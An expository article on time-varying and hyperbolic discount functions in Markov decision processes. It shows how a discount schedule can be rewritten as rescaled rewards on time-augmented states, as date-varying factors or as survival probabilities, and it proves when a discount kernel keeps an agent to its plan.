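# Time-varying discount functions as rewards on time-augmented states: when the rewriting works and when it fails

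## Rewards, states and discount functions

A discount function gives the weight a decision maker places on a reward according to when it arrives. A person who would rather have 1,000 euros now than in a year gives the later sum a smaller weight. Economists use discount functions to model saving and borrowing, and computer scientists use them to compare plans that may never end. The standard discount function multiplies the weight by the same constant for every step of delay. The usual method of finding the best plan relies on that constant, so it can fail with other discount functions, which are common in the study of human choice.

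*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen. It uses "time preference" for the narrower case of wanting the same utility sooner, though the mathematics is the same for both.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent making a sequence of choices in a world that responds partly by chance. At each date t = 0, 1, 2, … the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(s,a,s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on earlier events.

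A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the whole history of states and actions to the next action, or to a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, "exercise whenever the gym is open" is stationary if the state includes whether the gym is open. Adding "but only in January" makes the policy non-stationary unless the state also includes the month.

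With a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a run that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the discounted return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state.

One way to find it would be to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the totals. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this demands far more information than the agent needs, since it is enough to know what to do now, given the current state. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that resulted. Applied to a discounted return, the principle gives the equation that now bears his name, in which V*(s) is the best achievable value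 from state s:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

No date appears anywhere in it. The reason takes two lines:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …
= r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The bracket is the original formula started one date later. The same function V* therefore applies at every date, and if there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is optimal. Bellman similarly used a single function for processes that never end, in place of the sequence he needed for a fixed number of stages, which had one function for each number of stages remaining.

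If we replace the powers of γ with a general schedule D(0), D(1), D(2), …, where D(0) = 1, we can still factor D(1) out of every term after the first reward. The terms left in the bracket have weights 1, D(2)/D(1), D(3)/D(1) and so on. For the schedule 1/(1+t), these are 1, 2/3, 1/2, whereas the original weights began 1, 1/2, 1/3, so the bracket is a different formula from the original sum, and the next bracket will be different again. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, make this point using values computed "as though" the agent were starting at some later date n of its schedule. Under a constant discount factor, these values are always proportional to the ordinary ones and so rank policies in the same order, but other schedules don't guarantee this.

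### Four schedules

Skalse and Abate define a discount function as any function D from dates to numbers between 0 and 1 with D(0) = 1, so the weights need not fall over time. Four families account for most of the literature. They can usefully be compared by their one-step discount factor, γₜ = D(t+1)/D(t), which is the weight at one date divided by the weight at the date before.

| Schedule | Formula | Weights at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | One-step discount factors |
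|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γᵗ | 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.35 | 0.9 throughout |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1+kt) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, rising towards 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.95 | 1 at t = 0, then βδᵗ | 1, 0.57, 0.54, 0.51, 0.36 | 0.57 once, then 0.95 |
| Fixed horizon, H = 3 | 1 if t < H, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, then 0 at the cut-off |

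Exponential discounting is the case where the discount factor γ is constant. Economists usually write γ as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a rate of 5 per cent a year means a factor of about 0.952. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention two justifications for exponential discounting. It matches a fixed interest rate, and it describes an agent who dies with probability 1−γ at each step and cares about nothing that happens afterwards.

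Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and flatter later. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight over the first step but only an eleventh of its remaining weight between dates 9 and 10. Skalse and Abate cite many behavioural studies in which this shape fits human choices better than the exponential one.

The quasi-hyperbolic schedule keeps the steep first drop of the hyperbolic curve and replaces the rest with exponential decay. An immediate reward has full weight, and a reward t steps later has weight βδ^t. If β is below 1, it reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same extra factor. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968, and David Laibson's work in the 1990s made it popular. Fixed-horizon discounting is cruder still, since the agent counts every reward in full up to a time limit and ignores later ones.

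The schedules start at 1 only by convention. Lattimore and Hutter point out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

### The date of a reward and the date of evaluation

An agent applies these weights at date 0. If the agent reconsiders the remaining plan at date 5, the schedule D(t) does not determine how much weight a reward at date 8 should then get.

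Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguishes weighting a future pleasure by its delay from weighting it by its calendar date. His example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on the coming 26 September. He might give it a certain weight because the day is many months away or because it is his birthday. The two weights can be equal today, but as September approaches, the first will probably rise and the second will stay the same. Strotz thought economists had commonly overlooked the difference because it has no consequences in a theory that holds the present date fixed.

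Let D(τ,t) be the weight that the agent at evaluation date τ gives to a reward at date t, where t is no earlier than τ and D(τ,τ) = 1. The full table of these weights is the discount kernel, and D(t) is shorthand for D(0,t), the schedule of weights at evaluation date 0. Lattimore and Hutter call the kernel a "discount matrix", with one column for each evaluation date.

A kernel is delay-only if the weight depends only on the delay, so that D(τ,t) = d(t−τ) for some function d. Lattimore and Hutter call such a kernel "sliding". Hyperbolic discounting in the behavioural literature normally has this form, with the agent at each date τ weighting a reward at date t by 1/(1+k(t−τ)). Lattimore and Hutter also allow other kernels, partly because people seem to become less short-sighted as they get older, which no delay-only kernel can represent.

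The first schedule does not determine how an agent discounts at later dates, as the fixed horizon shows. Suppose that an agent at date 0 gives full weight to dates 0, 1 and 2, and none to anything later. If the agent always looks three dates ahead, its window at date 1 covers dates 1, 2 and 3. If the agent instead holds a contract that expires after date 2, only dates 1 and 2 count at date 1. The two kernels share the schedule D(t) at date 0 but differ from date 1 onwards.

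A delay-only kernel can also reverse a preference without any new information. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but thirty days later choose 100 dollars that day over 110 dollars the next. Hyperbolic weights with k = 0.2 per day reproduce this reversal. At first, the 110 dollars is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, and the 100 dollars is worth 100/7, or about 14.3. Thirty days later, the 110 dollars is worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7, and the 100 dollars is worth its full 100.

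### The gym decision

In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent at date 0 can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying gives a reward of −1 and leads to a second choice at date 1, between exercising and going home. Exercising gives −16, followed by a benefit worth 30 at date 2. Going home gives 0 at either date and ends the episode. Nothing is random, and every episode ends within three steps. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

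Seen from date 0, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth

−1 + (−16)/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

Going home at once is worth 0, and buying the membership and then going home is worth −1, so the full plan is the best of the three.

Suppose that the agent buys. At date 1 the price of the membership is in the past, and two steps of the plan remain. If the agent judges them afresh, with the delay counted from date 1, they are worth

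−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1,

while going home is still worth 0. The agent who bought the membership in order to exercise now prefers not to.

The rewards and the agent's knowledge are the same in both calculations, but the weight of the benefit relative to the weight of the effort changes. Exercising beats going home only if this ratio is above 16/30, or about 0.53. From date 0 the ratio is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, which is high enough. From date 1 it is 1/2, which is slightly too low.

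An agent with a constant discount factor γ cannot get into this position. At date 0 it values the plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where the bracket is its valuation of the remaining steps at date 1. If the whole expression is positive, the bracket must be positive too, so an agent that buys will also exercise. The agent buys when γ is above about 0.59, which is higher than the 0.53 needed for exercising, and an agent with a lower γ doesn't buy in the first place.

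It is not obvious which policy to call optimal for the hyperbolic agent, because the best policy differs between the two evaluation dates. What the agent does depends on whether it can commit to a policy in advance and whether it foresees that its preferences will change.

### Where the pieces come from

The Scottish economist John Rae was writing about the psychology of saving in 1834, and Frederick and colleagues trace the next century of work, which offered several competing motives to explain why people delay or bring forward their pleasures. Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into one discount rate in a five-page article of 1937. In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Fievet (2021) argues that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility by observing how a person would spread spending over time. For this he needed a rule for comparing utilities at different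 dates, and he chose the exponential weight e^(−πt), with a constant rate π, for simplicity. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people really maximise a sum of utilities weighted this way. The model still spread quickly, and Tjalling Koopmans gave it a set of axioms in 1960.

Samuelson noticed that, under his equations, a person makes the same spending decisions whether they discount from the beginning of the period or always from the present moment. He thought this was one of the less important points in the paper. Strotz made it the main question by asking what happens when the weights are not exponential and the person is free to reconsider. He concluded that people will in general abandon the plan that looked best at the start, even if everything turns out as they expected.

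One technique in dynamic programming for problems that do not fit its equations is to add the missing information to the state. An early example is a passing remark in Bellman's 1954 survey about a problem in continuous time. Bellman observed that if the quantity to be maximised depends explicitly on the date, adding a variable always reduces the problem to one in which it does not. The variable can be a clock that starts at zero and advances at a constant rate. Hinderer (1970), in *Foundations of Non-stationary Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time Parameter*, instead built a general theory for models that may change from date to date, with stationary and finite-horizon models as special cases. Jones and Peet (2018), in *Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework*, applied state augmentation to objectives that do not split into a sum over dates. They proved that every problem in a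 broad class of this kind has an augmented-state version that satisfies the principle of optimality and whose solutions yield solutions to the original problem.

Strotz's own formula suggests applying this technique to discounting. He wrote the value of a consumption path C, judged from date τ, as the integral over t of λ(t−τ)·u[C(t),t]. The weight for delay, λ, is outside the utility function u, while the weight for the calendar date is inside it, as part of what the consumption is worth on that day. For an agent who evaluates everything from date 0, delay and calendar date are the same number, so it should not matter whether a weight is inside or outside u. Can the whole schedule D(t) then be moved into the rewards, leaving an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor and a state that includes the date?

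## Rewriting a discount function as rewards on states that include time

If an agent judges everything from date 0, its discount function D can be rewritten as rewards on states that include time, and the proof takes one line of algebra. D can be built into the rewards, as Strotz's formula suggests, into a discount factor that changes from date to date, or into a chance that the process ends. All three versions have the same optimal policies, but they put different conditions on D and preserve different properties of individual runs.

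### Adding the date to the state

Any Markov decision process that starts in a state s₀ can be rewritten as a new process whose states are all the pairs (s,t), where s is an original state and t is the date. The new process starts in (s₀,0). If the agent takes action a in (s,t), the process moves to (s′,t+1) with probability P(s′|s,a). The date increases by one at every step, whatever the agent does.

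Adding time to the state is a long-standing technique in dynamic programming for problems that change over time. Hinderer's theory treats such problems directly, but Dimitri Bertsekas's textbooks reduce them to stationary problems by making the date part of the state. A reward that changes from Monday to Tuesday is then a fixed function of a state that includes the day.

Policies carry over exactly. A date-dependent policy on the old states gives a probability πₜ(a|s) to each action, for every date t and state s. A stationary policy on the new states gives a probability π̃(a|(s,t)) to each action, for every pair (s,t). Setting

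π̃(a|(s,t)) = πₜ(a|s)

turns either kind of policy into the other. Both are lists of action probabilities with one entry for each combination of s, t and a, so every policy of one kind has exactly one partner of the other kind.

Partners also generate the same runs with the same probabilities. Under the date-dependent policy, the run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ has probability

π₀(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π₁(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁).

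The corresponding run through (s₀,0), (s₁,1) and (s₂,2) has the same probability under the stationary policy, because the clock contributes only factors of 1. The same argument works for runs of any length.

Adding time to the state lets a stationary policy depend on the time step, which is useful because the usual methods search for stationary policies. A policy that was stationary on the original states becomes one that ignores the time step. An agent that remembers its whole history gains no information from the new state, since it could already count the steps.

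### Rescaled rewards

Choose any number γ above 0 and no greater than 1, and let the augmented reward be

R̃((s,t),a,(s′,t+1)) = [D(t)/γᵗ] · R(s,a,s′).

An agent with the constant discount factor γ multiplies whatever it receives at date t by γᵗ. If the original reward at that date was rₜ, its contribution to the new return is

γᵗ · [D(t)/γᵗ] · rₜ = D(t)rₜ.

This equals its contribution to the old return. The two returns therefore agree term by term on every run, so if one infinite sum converges, the other converges to the same number.

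The algebra works for almost any D. The weights may rise as well as fall. Where D(t) is zero, the new reward is zero, and the weights may become positive again afterwards. For example, an agent may care only about even dates, with weights 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. However, if D falls more slowly than γᵗ, the factor D(t)/γᵗ grows without limit, which is a problem because many standard theorems assume bounded rewards.

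The value of a later state also has a simple form. From (s,t) onwards, the new agent's return is

[D(t)rₜ + D(t+1)rₜ₊₁ + D(t+2)rₜ₊₂ + …] / γᵗ.

The bracket is the value of the rest of the run to the agent at date 0. Dividing it by the positive number γᵗ does not change the order of the alternatives, so the new agent at date t ranks the remaining plans as the agent at date 0 did.

In the gym example, the hyperbolic weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the rewards for buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit were −1, −16 and 30. With γ = 1/2, the factor D(t)/γᵗ is 1 at date 0, 1 again at date 1, and 4/3 at date 2. The new rewards are −1, −16 and 40, and the whole plan is worth

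−1 + (1/2)(−16) + (1/4)(40) = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1,

as before. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + (1/2)(40) = 4, while going home is worth 0, so the agent exercises. When the hyperbolic agent judged the same two steps afresh at date 1, they were worth −1. The rewritten agent follows the precommitted policy, the one that was best from date 0, and it needs no outside device to hold it to that policy.

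### One problem with many representations

Nothing in the proof singles out γ = 1/2. Other values give different rewards for the same problem:

| γ | Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Benefit | Whole plan, from date 0 | Exercising, from date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −8 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −8.89 | 12.35 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −16 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −80 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

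The constant γ in a rewritten problem does not indicate how patient the agent is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 would normally seem extremely impatient, but here it behaves just like the one with a factor of 0.9 because the benefit has grown to 1,000, which offsets the heavier discounting.

Suppose that D(t) and E(t) are two discount schedules with positive weights. If we multiply the reward at each date t by D(t)/E(t) and replace schedule D with schedule E, every return stays the same. We can therefore describe an exponential discounter as a hyperbolic one, or the reverse. So if rewards may depend on the date in any way, choices made at date 0 cannot refute the claim that a person discounts hyperbolically from date 0. The claim becomes testable once we restrict the rewards, for example by assuming that the same meal is worth the same on whatever day the person eats it.

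With γ = 1, the rewards include the entire discount schedule, and the agent adds them up. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their proposed measure of machine intelligence on sums of this kind. They observed that discounting keeps the total reward finite and expresses a preference about timing. They considered weighting the i-th reward by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead over a period proportional to its age, but chose a simpler rule that admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The total is then finite without a discount function, and any preference about timing is already in the rewards.

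Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. On cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. An agent at the top always slides back down, for a reward of 2^(−k). We can run the rewriting backwards by treating these as constant rewards of 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding, with a weight that halves on every cycle. Legg and Hutter placed the decline in the environment, but an observer could equally attribute it to the agent.

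The rewriting constructs rewards to match a given D, whereas Legg and Hutter restrict which environments count. Lattimore and Hutter called Legg and Hutter's approach elegant because it allows far more complex preferences about timing than a table of discount weights can. For instance, the reward for one activity could fade while the reward for another grew. They also saw a practical advantage in keeping the discount weights separate, because the agent's designer can then directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

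### Discount factors that vary with the date

We can instead leave the rewards alone and let the discount factor change. The one-step discount factors, γₜ = D(t+1)/D(t), multiply up to the original weights:

D(t) = γ₀ · γ₁ · … · γₜ₋₁.

Now measure the return from date t with the weights rescaled so that date t has weight 1. Taking γₜ out of every term after the first gives

rₜ + [D(t+1)/D(t)]rₜ₊₁ + [D(t+2)/D(t)]rₜ₊₂ + …
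= rₜ + γₜ(rₜ₊₁ + [D(t+2)/D(t+1)]rₜ₊₂ + …).

The terms in the round brackets are the same formula started one date later. The Bellman equation therefore returns, with a separate value function for each date:

V*ₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γₜV*ₜ₊₁(s′)]

For the gym, γ₀ is 1/2 and γ₁ is 2/3. We work backwards from date 2, when the benefit is worth 30. Exercising is worth −16 + (2/3)(30) = 4 at date 1, which is better than going home, so buying is worth −1 + (1/2)(4) = 1 at date 0. The factor between dates 1 and 2 is 2/3, the second step of the original schedule, whereas the reconsidering agent used 1/2.

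The value V*ₜ(s) is the date-0 value of the remaining rewards divided by D(t), and the rescaled-reward form divides that date-0 value by γᵗ instead. With γ = 1/2, the two happen to agree at date 1 in the gym example because D(1) is also 1/2.

The ratio that defines γ_t is undefined when D(t) is zero. If the weights reach zero at date H and stay there, γ_{H−1} is zero, so rewards from date H onward get zero weight. The later ratios are 0/0, but any finite numbers can replace them because the product already contains a zero. This form cannot represent a schedule such as 1, 0, 1, because the product cannot become positive again after a zero factor. It therefore works only for schedules that stay at zero once they reach it. Before then, the weights may rise, which makes some factors greater than 1.

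*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), a student project at the Technion, studied general discount functions after noting that the well-analysed cases were no discounting and a constant rate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) derived an optimality equation for discount factors that vary with time in problems that last a random number of steps.

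Chen and Allen (2025) give the fullest recent statement in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*. They let the transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors change with the date, and the discount factors may also depend on the transition just made. Part of their motivation comes from finance, where analysts often price a bond with a separate interest rate for each payment date, and where Japan's eight years of negative interest rates from February 2016 correspond to discount factors above 1.

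Chen and Allen require non-negative factors and rewards whose size never exceeds some bound B. They also require one fixed number C such that, for every date t, the weights from t onwards sum to less than C when the weight at t is reset to 1. No value can then exceed BC. With a constant factor γ below 1, the weights from any date sum to 1/(1−γ), which gives the familiar bound B/(1−γ). Their remaining condition is that the product of the largest possible factors tends to zero, which follows automatically when the factors depend only on the date.

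Under these conditions, they prove that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state at every date. They also prove that any optimal policy satisfies the date-indexed Bellman equation and that any solution of the equation is optimal. If the environment and the factors do not change over time, then, as in the ordinary theory, the optimal values are the same at every date and the agent can use the rule from any one date forever.

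The limit on accumulated weights is a strong requirement. The hyperbolic schedule 1/(1+t) fails it because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The schedule 1/(1+t)² also fails, even though its sum from date 0 is finite, at about 1.64. After we reset the weight at date t to 1, the sum from t onwards is at least 1+t, so no single number C limits it for every t.

A cut-off date removes the problem. Chen and Allen treat a finite horizon H as the case where the discount factors are zero from H onwards, and the earlier factors can then be any non-negative numbers. The agent computes values backwards from H, visiting each date once. Chen and Allen also show that when the conditions for an unlimited horizon hold, values computed this way approach the true values as H grows.

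Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, similarly assume a known, finite horizon for their main general-discounting algorithm. They point out that hyperbolic one-step factors approach 1. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on each update shrinking the error in the value function by at least a fixed proportion, and a factor close to 1 barely shrinks it.

Chen and Allen also relate the date-indexed functions to the augmented state. The value of the pair (t,s) in the problem with time in the state equals Vₜ(s) in the problem with date-indexed functions, and policies correspond in the same way, so the two formulations differ only in notation.

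### Survival instead of discounting

The discount weights can also be probabilities. After each reward, let the process continue with probability γₜ and otherwise end, with no further rewards. The agent doesn't discount what it receives. It is still collecting rewards at date t only if the process has survived every earlier step, which happens with probability

γ₀ · γ₁ · … · γₜ₋₁ = D(t).

If the draws that end the process are independent of everything else, the expected reward collected at date t is D(t) times the expected reward at that date in the original process. Summing over dates gives the original expected return, provided that the sum of D(t) times the expected absolute reward at date t is finite. If a reward depends on the next state, the agent collects it before the draw.

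For a constant discount factor, the result is standard, and the number of steps follows a geometric distribution. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the result to Cyrus Derman's work of 1970 and give a short proof. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers the continuous-time version, where the process ends at a rate λ(t) that depends on time. The probability of surviving until t is again the discount function. For the discount function 1/(1+kt), the rate is k/(1+kt).

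In discrete time with k = 1, the chance of ending falls with each step, from 1/2 at the first to 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Under the quasi-hyperbolic schedule with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the chance is 43 per cent at the first step and 5 per cent at every later one.

Since γₜ is now a probability, it can't exceed 1, so D must never increase. D can drop to zero at date H, which means that the process is certain to have ended by then. If D falls towards a positive number, that number is the probability that the process never ends. Even when the process is certain to end eventually, its average length can be infinite. The expected number of rewards is D(0) + D(1) + D(2) + …, which is 10 for exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 but infinite for the hyperbolic schedule.

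The final draw must also be independent of the policy. Ribera Borrell and colleagues mainly study processes that stop when they reach a target, such as a robot arriving at its destination. The policy affects how long such a process lasts, and therefore the probability of still collecting rewards at date t, so no single D(t) describes every policy.

The survival reading has a different limitation when an objective combines several discount factors. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, considered objectives that add up several costs, each discounted by its own constant factor. Shwartz showed that in general these objectives describe processes in which the decision maker has only partial information, rather than processes running on several time scales. Rescaled rewards handle the same objective without any such interpretation. If the rewards r₁ and r₂ have their own discount factors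 γ₁ and γ₂, the agent with γ = 1 receives γ₁ᵗr₁ + γ₂ᵗr₂ in the state (s,t).

### How much the rewriting preserves

Two decision problems can be equivalent in several senses. In the strongest sense, every run has the same return in both. In a weaker sense, ranking all policies by expected return gives the same order in both. A still weaker sense requires only that the two problems have the same optimal policies, and the weakest requires only that an observer would see the agent act the same way in both.

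Rescaled rewards and varying factors both give every run its original return from date 0, so they preserve the ranking of policies, the optimal policies and the behaviour of an agent who follows one of them. (If several policies are optimal, the agent has to break the tie in the same way in both problems.)

Survival gives the same expected returns and hence the same ranking, but Ribera Borrell and colleagues note that it is equivalent only in expectation. The gym plan shows how large the difference can be. With rescaled rewards or varying factors, the plan returns exactly 1. With survival, the agent always pays for the membership. Half the time the process ends there, for a return of −1. With probability 1/6, it ends after the exercise, for a return of −17. With probability 1/3, the agent reaches the benefit and gets −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. The average is

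(1/2)(−1) + (1/6)(−17) + (1/3)(13) = 1,

although no single run returns 1.

The difference doesn't matter to an agent who cares only about expected return, but it does to one who dislikes risk. One criterion in Moghimi and colleagues is entropic risk, which scores a random return G as −(1/c) log E[e^(−cG)], where a larger c means a stronger dislike of bad outcomes. With c = 0.5, a certain return of 1 scores 1, so the agent buys the membership. The survival version of the same plan scores about −13.4, mainly because of the one-in-six chance of losing 17, so the agent goes home.

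Rescaling later values can also change such an agent's choices, because multiplying every return by the same positive number can change their ranking under entropic risk. Moghimi and colleagues therefore multiply the return from date t by D(t) again before they apply the risk criterion. They also include the rewards already collected in the state, because the criterion applies to the total.

Two problems can rank policies in the same order but have different returns, even without added randomness. The simplest way to get such a pair is to double every reward. A subtler way is reward shaping, which Chen and Allen extend to varying discount factors. It adds γₜΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φₜ(s) is a chosen function of state and time. After discounting, the first term at each step cancels the second term at the next, so the added terms sum to −Φ₀(s₀) over a whole run, as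 long as the discounted value of Φ tends to zero. This sum is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the order doesn't change.

The optimal policy can stay the same even when the ranking of plans changes. Suppose that, before any rewriting, going home after buying the membership gave a reward of 3 instead of 0. From date 0, buying and then going home would be worth −1 + 3/2 = 0.5. It would now rank above going home immediately, which is worth 0, but still below buying and exercising, which is worth 1.

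Matching behaviour is even weaker evidence, because an observer sees only the situations that arise. Suppose two agents face the original gym rewards with constant discount factors of 0.50 and 0.55. Both go home at date 0. If someone gave them a membership, only the agent with the factor of 0.55 would exercise, but without one they behave identically. In the survival version, the observer also sees less of each run, because the agent acts as it would in the original problem but stops when the process ends.

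All of this assumes that the agent sticks to its judgement at date 0. At that date, a person who discounts hyperbolically by delay agrees with an agent that maximizes the rewritten rewards, and both buy a gym membership. At date 1, the agent goes to the gym but the person goes home.

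## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plan

Whether an agent keeps to its plan depends on its whole kernel, not only on its schedule at date 0. Lattimore and Hutter found the condition that determines which kernels keep an agent to its plan.

They call a kernel time consistent if, in every possible environment, a plan that is best from one evaluation date remains best from every later one. Their theorem is that a kernel has this property exactly when there is, for each date τ, a positive number α(τ) with

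D(τ,t) = α(τ) · D(0,t) for every t from τ onwards.

Each later schedule must therefore be a rescaled copy of the first one over the dates that remain.

### A choice between two dated rewards

Such kernels are consistent because rescaling a schedule does not change how it ranks plans.

To show that no other kernel is consistent, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with a single choice, between a reward x at date t₁ and a reward y at date t₂, where τ ≤ t₁ < t₂. Suppose for simplicity that all weights are positive. From date 0, the agent is indifferent when D(0,t₁)x = D(0,t₂)y, or equivalently y/x = D(0,t₁)/D(0,t₂). This ratio is the agent's exchange rate between the two dates. From date τ, the exchange rate is D(τ,t₁)/D(τ,t₂).

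If the two exchange rates differ, we can pick rewards for which y/x lies strictly between them. The agent then prefers the later reward from one evaluation date and the earlier reward from the other, so it abandons its plan. In a consistent kernel the exchange rates must therefore be equal, and rearranging gives

D(τ,t₁)/D(0,t₁) = D(τ,t₂)/D(0,t₂).

Since t₁ and t₂ could be any two remaining dates, this ratio has the same value, α(τ), for all of them.

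In the gym example, a person who discounts by delay has an exchange rate between dates 1 and 2 that is 1.5 when judged from date 0 and 2 when judged from date 1. Since the effort is 16, a person with a membership would plan to exercise and then not do it for any benefit between 24 and 32, including the original 30. With a benefit of 40 they would plan to exercise and then do it, and with a benefit of 20 they would never plan to.

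An inconsistent kernel can thus go unnoticed for a long time, so the definition has to cover every environment. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. They compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier. With exponential discounting, the agent never broke its plans at any discount factor they tried. With hyperbolic discounting, they tried values of k from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2, and the agent broke its plans only at k = 1.8, where it did so 200 times. Lattimore and Hutter similarly suggest that game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth rarely seem to suffer from serious inconsistency because few games have rewards that would expose it.

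An agent loses little value if its kernel nearly meets the condition. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between two schedules by adding up the absolute differences between their weights over the dates they share. They use these distances to bound the value, judged from date 0, that an agent loses by choosing afresh at every date instead of following its original plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the sum of the distances between successive schedules, plus the distance between the first and the last, up to a date after which the remaining rewards are negligible. The bound is useful if all the schedules keep the scale of the first one, because the distances in a consistent kernel are then zero. For example, rounding errors in exponential weights can't make an agent lose much value.

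### The multiplicative property

Since D(τ,τ) = 1, putting t = τ into the theorem gives α(τ) = 1/D(0,τ), and therefore

D(τ,t) = D(0,t)/D(0,τ).

This is the multiplicative property in another form. For any dates s, u and t in that order,

D(s,u) · D(u,t) = [D(0,u)/D(0,s)] · [D(0,t)/D(0,u)] = D(0,t)/D(0,s) = D(s,t).

Conversely, if we set s to 0 in D(s,t) = D(s,u)D(u,t) and divide by D(0,u), we get the formula back. With positive weights, a kernel is time consistent exactly when it is multiplicative.

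Any positive schedule at date 0 therefore belongs to exactly one consistent kernel. For the hyperbolic schedule 1/(1+t), that kernel is (1+τ)/(1+t). This is the product of the one-step discount factors between τ and t, so an agent that follows the date-indexed Bellman equation discounts with this kernel.

Lamont and colleagues give another consistent kernel that is not exponential. If dates start at 1 and a reward at date t always has the weight t^(−β), the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. With β = 2, delaying a reward from date 1 to date 2 reduces its weight to a quarter, but delaying it from date 10 to date 11 reduces its weight only to 83 per cent. The agent foresees this change and allows for it in its plans, so it has no reason to revise them.

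The convention D(τ,τ) = 1 excludes some consistent agents. For example, an agent that cares only about even dates gives a reward at date 1 no weight, either in advance or on the day, so D(1,1) = 0. Lattimore and Hutter don't impose the convention, so their theorem covers this agent too.

### Why delay-only discounting must be exponential

Suppose that a consistent kernel is also delay-only, so that D(τ,t) = d(t−τ). The formula D(τ,t) = D(0,t)/D(0,τ) becomes d(t−τ) = d(t)/d(τ). If we write m for the delay τ and n for the delay t−τ, this is

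d(m+n) = d(m) · d(n).

Taking n = 1 shows that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by d(1). Hence d(n) = d(1)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1). This is the discrete-time version of Strotz's result. He worked in continuous time, where the same equation leads to an exponential under mild conditions such as continuity.

Strotz's result assumes that the discount weight depends only on the delay. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, notes that Burness had already relaxed this assumption by letting the weight depend on both the planning date and the date of consumption. Consistency then requires the weight to be a product of two factors, one for each date, like 1/D(0,τ) and D(0,t) in the formula above.

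*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) classifies kernels by whether they are multiplicative and whether they are delay-only, a property it calls time homogeneity. The two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of kernel. The examples below follow the paper's, with numbers chosen so that the last three agree at date 0.

| Kernel | D(0,1) | D(1,2) | D(0,1) × D(1,2) | D(0,2) | Multiplicative? | Delay-only? |
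|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| Survival, (1+τ)/(1+t) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic by delay, 1/(1+(t−τ)) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic with changing k, 1/(1+(1+τ)(t−τ)) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | No | No |

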